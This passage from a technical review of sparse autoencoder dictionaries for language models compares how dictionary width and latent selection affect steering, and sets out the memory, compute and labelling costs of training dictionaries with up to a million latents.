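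The scores reported earlier for the three narrow dictionaries that differed only in their seed spanned 18.4 percentage points, with a standard deviation of about 10 points. If every width varied this much, it would take about nine seeds per width for a 10-point difference between the averages of two widths to reach two standard errors. This estimate is rough because it comes from three runs, and their spread was the largest in the study. Even so, a researcher who compares one dictionary per width could easily mistake a lucky seed for an effect of width.

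The dictionary that steered best had 32,768 latents, with 16 active per input, but it is weak evidence that width helps steering. Kendiukhov trained only one seed at that setting, and only 10.5% of the latents, or about 3,400, were alive. The penalised Pythia dictionary also had far fewer live latents than its nominal width.

Reconstruction error did not predict which dictionary was best for steering either. The dictionary with the lowest error, 0.023, recovered 53.5%, close to the median. The best one for steering had an error of 0.067, worse than average. Lower error is the most reliable benefit of extra width, but this result makes it a weaker reason to choose a wide dictionary.

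### Choosing a latent

How researchers pick latents may explain more of the variation in steering results than width does. Much of the evidence comes from AxBench, a benchmark that Wu and colleagues introduced in 2025. It tests whether a steering method can bring a particular concept into a language model's answers to ordinary instructions. Another language model rates each answer 0, 1 or 2 for fluency, for following the instruction and for including the concept. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so it is zero if any of them is zero. For example, steering with a latent for China made Gemma describe Beijing when the user had asked about Montgomery, Alabama, and the answer scored 2 for the concept but 0 overall.

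Wu and colleagues found that SAEs steered worse than simple baselines and that prompting worked best. Jørgensen and Hansen argue that this result depended partly on how the latents were selected and labelled. Existing labels came from language models that read texts on which a latent fired. Jørgensen and Hansen instead used tags that users had assigned to posts on Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites.

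1. For each latent and post, they calculated the share of tokens on which the latent fired. The latent "predicted" a tag if this share exceeded a threshold.
2. They scored every pair of latent and tag by how well the predictions matched the tags, using the best of 19 thresholds.
3. They discarded tags with fewer than 50 posts and latents with a low output score, a quick estimate of steering ability from a 2025 paper by Arad and colleagues.
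4. They kept the 50 best remaining pairs.

With dictionaries of about 131,000 latents for Gemma 2 9B, latents selected this way scored close to AxBench's LoRA reference on several sites. LoRA trains a small set of weights added to the model, so it can change the model in far more ways than a single steering direction can. Prompting still scored higher than steering.

The match with LoRA may overstate how well the dictionaries steer, because LoRA was scored on AxBench's own concepts and the dictionaries on simpler tags such as "baseball". Prompting also scored higher with these tags. A comparison in which all latents kept their original labels gives clearer evidence that selection matters. Latents that the new procedure selected without using the output score still steered better than randomly chosen ones.

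Jørgensen and Hansen varied sparsity but not width, so their results cannot show whether 131,000 latents were necessary. Their matching score does suit wide dictionaries, however. It is a modified F1,

$$F = \frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP + w\,FP + FN}, \qquad w = \frac{(1-\pi_0)\,\pi}{\pi_0\,(1-\pi)},$$

where $TP$, $FP$ and $FN$ count correct detections, false alarms and misses, $\pi$ is the share of posts with the tag, and $\pi_0$ is set to 0.001. For a tag on 1% of posts, $w$ is about 10, so a false alarm costs ten times as much as a miss.

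Suppose one latent fires on all ten posts with a tag and on three others, while a more specific latent fires on a quarter of the tagged posts and on nothing else. The general latent has a much higher ordinary F1, 0.87 compared with 0.40, but the modified score is about 0.40 for both. Selecting latents by the modified score can therefore make good use of the specific latents that splitting produces. Jørgensen and Hansen initially had poor results with the ordinary F1, but it seemed to work well once they required at least 50 posts per tag.

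Steering with a specific latent can still produce the wrong variety of a behaviour. One latent labelled "training" made Gemma fill a drawing of a house with the word "hypertrophy" (muscle growth). Another, labelled "equipment", made it give advice about shoes. The judge scored both answers zero for the concept. Jørgensen and Hansen treat the "training" score as the judge's mistake, but both cases could also be explained by labels that are broader than their latents. Repeating the test with a narrower dictionary could show whether feature splitting is responsible.

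Widening a dictionary also makes chance matches more likely. Jørgensen and Hansen found in simulations that their score varied widely when a tag had few positive examples. Raising the minimum number of posts reduces this problem but excludes rare topics, which are the most likely to need a wide dictionary.

Of these studies, only Duan's applied the same selection methods at two widths. With the full set of predictors, choosing clean latents over messy ones changed collateral spread more than changing the width did. Selection affected stability less than width did in the narrower dictionary, but slightly more in the wider one.

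Chatzoudis and colleagues found a much larger gain from selecting latents, but the gain did not depend on the dictionary. They retrieved images similar to the one being classified and amplified latents that were more active in images of the same class. When they knew the retrieved images' true classes, accuracy on CIFAR-100 rose to 81.95%, compared with 64.52% when they amplified every active latent equally. Steering with the same images but no dictionary reached 81.85%, so nearly all the gain came from the extra information in the images.

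Automated interpretability scores are a poor substitute for such information. Wider dictionaries tend to score higher on them, but a latent that is easy to describe may still have little effect on what the model writes. Jedryszek and Crook found a rank correlation of only 0.06 between a latent's interpretability score and its steering success in the ordinary Pythia dictionary, and 0.14 in the penalised one. Jørgensen and Hansen cite a 2025 study by Wang and colleagues that found a stronger link in very sparse JumpReLU dictionaries, although Jørgensen and Hansen's own results were similar at high and low sparsity.

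## What a million-latent dictionary costs to train

Steering uses a single column of a dictionary, but a researcher has to train the whole dictionary to get it. Memory and computation per token grow in proportion to width, and a wide dictionary may also need more tokens. A million-latent dictionary for one layer of a small language model barely fits on a single large GPU, and only with two memory-saving techniques.

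### Memory

A dictionary has one encoder weight and one decoder weight for every pairing of a latent with an activation coordinate. With $M$ latents and $n$ coordinates, that makes $2Mn$ weights, plus comparatively few biases. Activations in Gemma 2 2B have 2,304 coordinates, so a dictionary of 1,048,576 latents has

$$2 \times 1{,}048{,}576 \times 2{,}304 \approx 4.83 \text{ billion weights.}$$

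The language model itself has only about 2.6 billion.

During training, the GPU also holds, for each weight, a gradient and two running averages that Adam, the usual optimizer, uses to scale the updates. The weight, its gradient and the two averages each take 4 bytes in full precision, so the dictionary needs 16 bytes per weight, or 72 GiB in total (a GiB is about 1.07 billion bytes). An Nvidia H100 GPU has about 79 GiB of usable memory, which leaves about 7 GiB. That is too little for the encoder's output, which has one number for each token and latent. For a batch of 4,096 tokens, the output is 4.3 billion numbers, or 16 GiB in full precision.

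Goodfire measured memory and time on one H100, with 4,096 tokens per training step. In the table, "low precision" means 16-bit weights and 8-bit running averages.

| Latents | Method | Peak memory, GiB | Seconds per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 262,144 | Full precision | 49.57 | 0.1787 |
| 262,144 | Low precision | 22.46 | 0.1269 |
| 524,288 | Low precision | 44.63 | 0.2552 |
| 524,288 | Low precision, recomputation | 22.93 | 0.3537 |
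| 1,048,576 | Full precision, recomputation | Does not fit | – |
| 1,048,576 | Low precision, recomputation | 45.54 | 0.8021 |

Low precision makes each step faster and reduces the memory per weight from 16 bytes to about 6, which brings the 72 GiB down to about 27 GiB. Recomputation reduces the memory needed for the encoder's output. Instead of storing all of that output until the gradients are ready, the training code processes the latents in blocks of 65,536 and recalculates each block when it needs it. This roughly halves peak memory but makes each step 31 to 39% slower. With recomputation alone, full precision reaches 524,288 latents, and adding low precision doubles that to 1,048,576.

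These savings are easy to lose by accident. In Goodfire's first attempt, every precision setting hit the same width limit because the code combined the encoder's output with a few small full-precision quantities, such as a bias, which converted the whole output to full precision. Fixing this reduced memory use at the old width limit from 42.72 to 22.46 GiB.

At 0.8021 seconds per step, training one layer's dictionary on 500 million tokens takes 27.2 hours. Goodfire recommends adding stochastic rounding, which rounds each running average up or down at random so that small changes are preserved on average. This raises the time to 27.6 hours. Covering all 26 layers of Gemma 2 2B would take one GPU about 30 days. Training a single layer on 16 billion tokens, as Gemma Scope did at this width, would take about 37 days.

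Goodfire ran the million-latent dictionary for only 200 steps, to confirm that it trains, and measured quality only up to 524,288 latents. It tested the effect of low precision mainly at 32,768 latents. At that width, 8-bit averages changed probing scores by less than the benchmark could detect, and stochastic rounding reduced the error at the start marker from 23 times the full-precision level to about twice that level. In Matryoshka dictionaries, however, 8-bit averages without stochastic rounding lowered the average probing AUC by 0.0061, a small but statistically significant loss.

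Low precision can also change sparsity without a visible sign in the training loss. With the same sparsity penalty, a JumpReLU dictionary ended with an L0 of 17 in full precision, 70 with 8-bit averages, and 86 when stochastic rounding was added. Since L0 affects probing more clearly than width does, someone comparing a wide low-precision dictionary with a narrow full-precision one could mistake an effect of L0 for an effect of width. Keeping full-precision averages for only the thresholds largely prevented the problem, though Goodfire tested this in only one short run.

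### Compute and training tokens

An ordinary training step takes about six arithmetic operations per weight and token, so training on $T$ tokens takes

$$C \approx 6 \times 2Mn \times T = 12MnT.$$

At a fixed number of tokens, a dictionary 64 times as wide takes 64 times as much compute. Goodfire's timings closely match this linear scaling. Low-precision steps without recomputation took 0.1269 seconds at 262,144 latents, 0.2552 seconds at 524,288 and 0.3842 seconds at 786,432.

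Most latents are inactive on any given token, so Gao and colleagues wrote GPU code that skips most of the multiplications by zero. This cuts compute by up to a factor of six. Compute still grows with width, because the encoder has to calculate a value for every latent to determine which ones are active.

Wider dictionaries also need more tokens to converge. Based on Gao and colleagues' estimate of that increase, compute to convergence grows as width to the power 1.6 or 1.65, so each doubling of width roughly triples the compute. Gao and colleagues add that this estimate must fail at some width, because otherwise the number of tokens that usefully update each latent would approach zero. If tokens eventually must grow in proportion to width, each doubling will quadruple the compute.

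Running the language model to produce activations takes the same amount of compute at any dictionary width. For Gemma 2 2B, this is about 5 billion operations per token, or half that if the model stops at a middle layer. Training the dictionary takes about 0.45 billion operations per token for 16,384 latents and 29 billion for 1,048,576. Someone who generates activations for just one dictionary therefore needs only six to ten times as much total compute for the wider one, given the same tokens. The ratio approaches 64 when many dictionaries share stored activations.

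### Costs of the released suites

DeepMind's Gemma Scope is the best documented case. Lieberum and colleagues used over 20% as much compute as OpenAI used to train GPT-3, and Google DeepMind (2024) put the figure at about 15% of the compute used to train Gemma 2 9B. The main release contains more than 400 dictionaries, or over 2,000 counting the versions with different sparsity.

Dictionaries with 16,384 latents cover every layer of Gemma 2 2B and 9B, while those with a million latents cover only three layers of each model. A million-latent dictionary is 64 times as wide and was trained on four times as many tokens, so it took about 256 times as much compute. That is about ten times the compute used to train the narrower dictionaries on the residual stream at all 26 layers of the 2B model, at one sparsity setting. For an intermediate width of 131,000 latents, eight of Google's TPUv3 chips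 processed a batch in 45 milliseconds. At that rate, 8 billion tokens take about 24 hours.

Lieberum and colleagues saved about 20 pebibytes of activations to disk (a pebibyte is about a million GiB). Activations for 8 billion tokens at one location in the 9B model took up about 100 tebibytes, or a tenth of a pebibyte. Dictionary width affects storage only by changing the number of training tokens, and dictionaries of several widths can share the same saved activations. The team estimated that storing activations for 10 to 100 days was typically at least ten times cheaper than regenerating them once.

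*Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) kept the same pattern on larger models, with dictionaries for five Gemma 3 models of 270 million to 27 billion parameters. Dictionaries with about 16,000 and 256,000 latents cover every layer, but single-layer dictionaries with a million latents cover only the residual stream at four layers of each model. According to Google DeepMind (2025), the project stored about 110 petabytes of data, roughly five times as much as Gemma Scope, and trained over a trillion parameters. These totals include models that span several layers, so they overstate what the wide SAEs alone required.

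The widest dictionaries in *Llama Scope* (He, Shu and colleagues, 2024) have 131,072 latents. The suite has 256 dictionaries trained on Llama 3.1 8B, half at that width and half at 32,768 latents. By the weight formula, they have about 172 billion weights in total, four fifths of them in the wider half. The researchers used 16-bit numbers throughout to save memory.

### Paying for dead latents

In ordinary training, a dead latent takes as much memory and encoder compute as a live one. A dictionary with 65% dead latents, such as the widest one for Claude 3 Sonnet, therefore uses almost three times as much memory and encoder compute per live latent as one with none. Widening the Sonnet dictionary from about 4 million to 34 million latents added 29 million latents but only about 9 million live ones.

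Training can largely avoid wasting compute on dead latents. At 16 million latents, Gao and colleagues' remedies add about 10% to the compute, and the few latents that still die raise the compute per live latent by only 8%. These remedies may be unnecessary at moderate widths, where He and colleagues used no auxiliary loss and found that dead latents were rarely a problem. Deleting dead latents after training saves storage without changing the reconstruction, but it doesn't recover the compute used to train them.

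### Cheaper designs

*Efficient Dictionary Learning with Switch Sparse Autoencoders* (Mudide, Engels and colleagues, 2024) reduces compute by splitting the dictionary into $N$ smaller ones, called experts. A small routing network picks one expert for each activation, and only that expert encodes and reconstructs it, so compute per token falls by nearly a factor of $N$. With eight experts, a million-latent dictionary would take about as much compute as an ordinary one with 131,072 latents. The GPUs would still have to hold all the weights, gradients and running averages, although different GPUs can hold different experts.

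On GPT-2 small, with 32 active latents, Switch SAEs often reached the same error as TopK dictionaries with about a tenth of the compute. At equal width, Switch SAEs reconstructed less well than TopK, though the gap narrowed as width increased. In a single test on Gemma 2 2B, with 65,536 latents and eight experts, the Switch SAE explained 95.5% of the variance, compared with 96.1% for TopK.

Mudide and colleagues attribute the gap to duplication. Each activation goes to only one expert, so several experts may need their own latent for the same concept. Between 5 and 10% of the experts' decoder columns had a near-duplicate (cosine similarity above 0.9), while the TopK dictionary had none.

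Duplication could matter more for probing than for reconstruction. If a concept's occurrences go equally to two experts, each expert's latent fires on only half of them, and a one-latent probe would reach an AUC of 0.75, the same as if the concept had split. Steering by adding a duplicated column should still work normally, but suppressing the concept would require finding every copy. Mudide and colleagues did not test probing or steering, but they warn that duplication may complicate steering.

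Another way to save compute is to train on fewer tokens, as Vafaii and colleagues do with their encoder-free method. But they first used 500 million tokens to measure the variances and correlations of the activations, which the method needs to rescale its inputs. The language model has to process those tokens too, which offsets part of the saving.

### Costs after training

With 16-bit weights, the million-latent dictionary takes up 9 GiB, and a set for all 26 layers of Gemma 2 2B would take up 234 GiB. Lieberum and colleagues trained in 32 bits but found that using 16 bits afterwards barely affected reconstruction or the language model's loss.

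Encoding a token with all million latents takes about 4.8 billion operations, nearly as many as running Gemma 2 2B. Encoding it with 16,384 latents takes about 1.5% of the model's operations. The wide dictionary would therefore almost double the compute of a monitoring system that reads every latent at one layer.

Many applications, however, do not need the whole dictionary. Steering by adding a latent needs only its decoder column of 2,304 numbers. A finished probe with 16 latents needs only 16 rows of the encoder if each latent has a fixed threshold, as in JumpReLU. A TopK dictionary has to calculate every latent to find the $k$ largest, but He and colleagues replaced TopK with a threshold after training, so each latent's activation no longer depends on the others. For these uses, a wider dictionary mainly adds the work of finding the right latents.

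Labelling is one way to find them, and its cost grows with the number of live latents. SAEBench's method needs at least two language model calls per latent, one to write a description and one to test it, or about 33,000 calls for 16,384 latents and 2.1 million for 1,048,576. More thorough tests cost more. Gao and colleagues judged it extremely expensive to have GPT-4 simulate activations widely enough to measure an explanation's precision.

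Rare latents are also harder to label, because a label requires examples of the latent firing. Collecting ten activations of a latent that fires once in 10 million tokens takes about 100 million tokens of text. Researchers can reduce this work by using labelled data to pick candidate latents, as k-sparse probes do, and describing only those. This works only for concepts chosen in advance, so someone browsing a dictionary for unexpected concepts would still want every latent labelled.

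### The price of a lower reconstruction error

OpenAI's scaling law for GPT-4 allows a rough comparison of training compute with the reduction in error. At an L0 of 32, widening a dictionary 64-fold, from 16,384 to 1,048,576 latents, lowers the normalised error by 0.151, from 0.507 to 0.356. Let one unit of compute be the amount needed to train the narrower dictionary. That dictionary lowers the error from 1 to 0.507, so training it takes about 0.02 units for each 0.01 of error removed. The table shows the compute needed for the further reduction, counting only dictionary training.

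| Training tokens | Compute for the wide dictionary, units | Extra units per 0.01 of error removed |
|---|---|---|
| Equal at both widths | 64 | 4.2 |
| Four times as many for the wide one, as in Gemma Scope | 256 | 17 |
| Enough for convergence at each width | 780 to 960 | 51 to 63 |

Even when both dictionaries are trained on the same number of tokens, each further 0.01 reduction in error takes about 200 times as much compute as it did in the narrow dictionary. When both are trained to convergence, it takes 2,500 to 3,100 times as much. The estimates in the top two rows are also optimistic, because the law describes converged dictionaries, and a wide dictionary trained on too few tokens would not reach an error of 0.356.

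Raising L0 from 32 to 128 at the narrow width would give about half of this gain with hardly any extra compute in ordinary training, but it would make the code less sparse.

Most of the compute also goes to the last few doublings. With equal tokens, going from 16,384 to 32,768 latents reduces error by 0.033 for one extra unit of compute. Going from 524,288 to 1,048,576 reduces it by 0.019 for 32 extra units, so each 0.01 reduction takes about 56 times as much compute.
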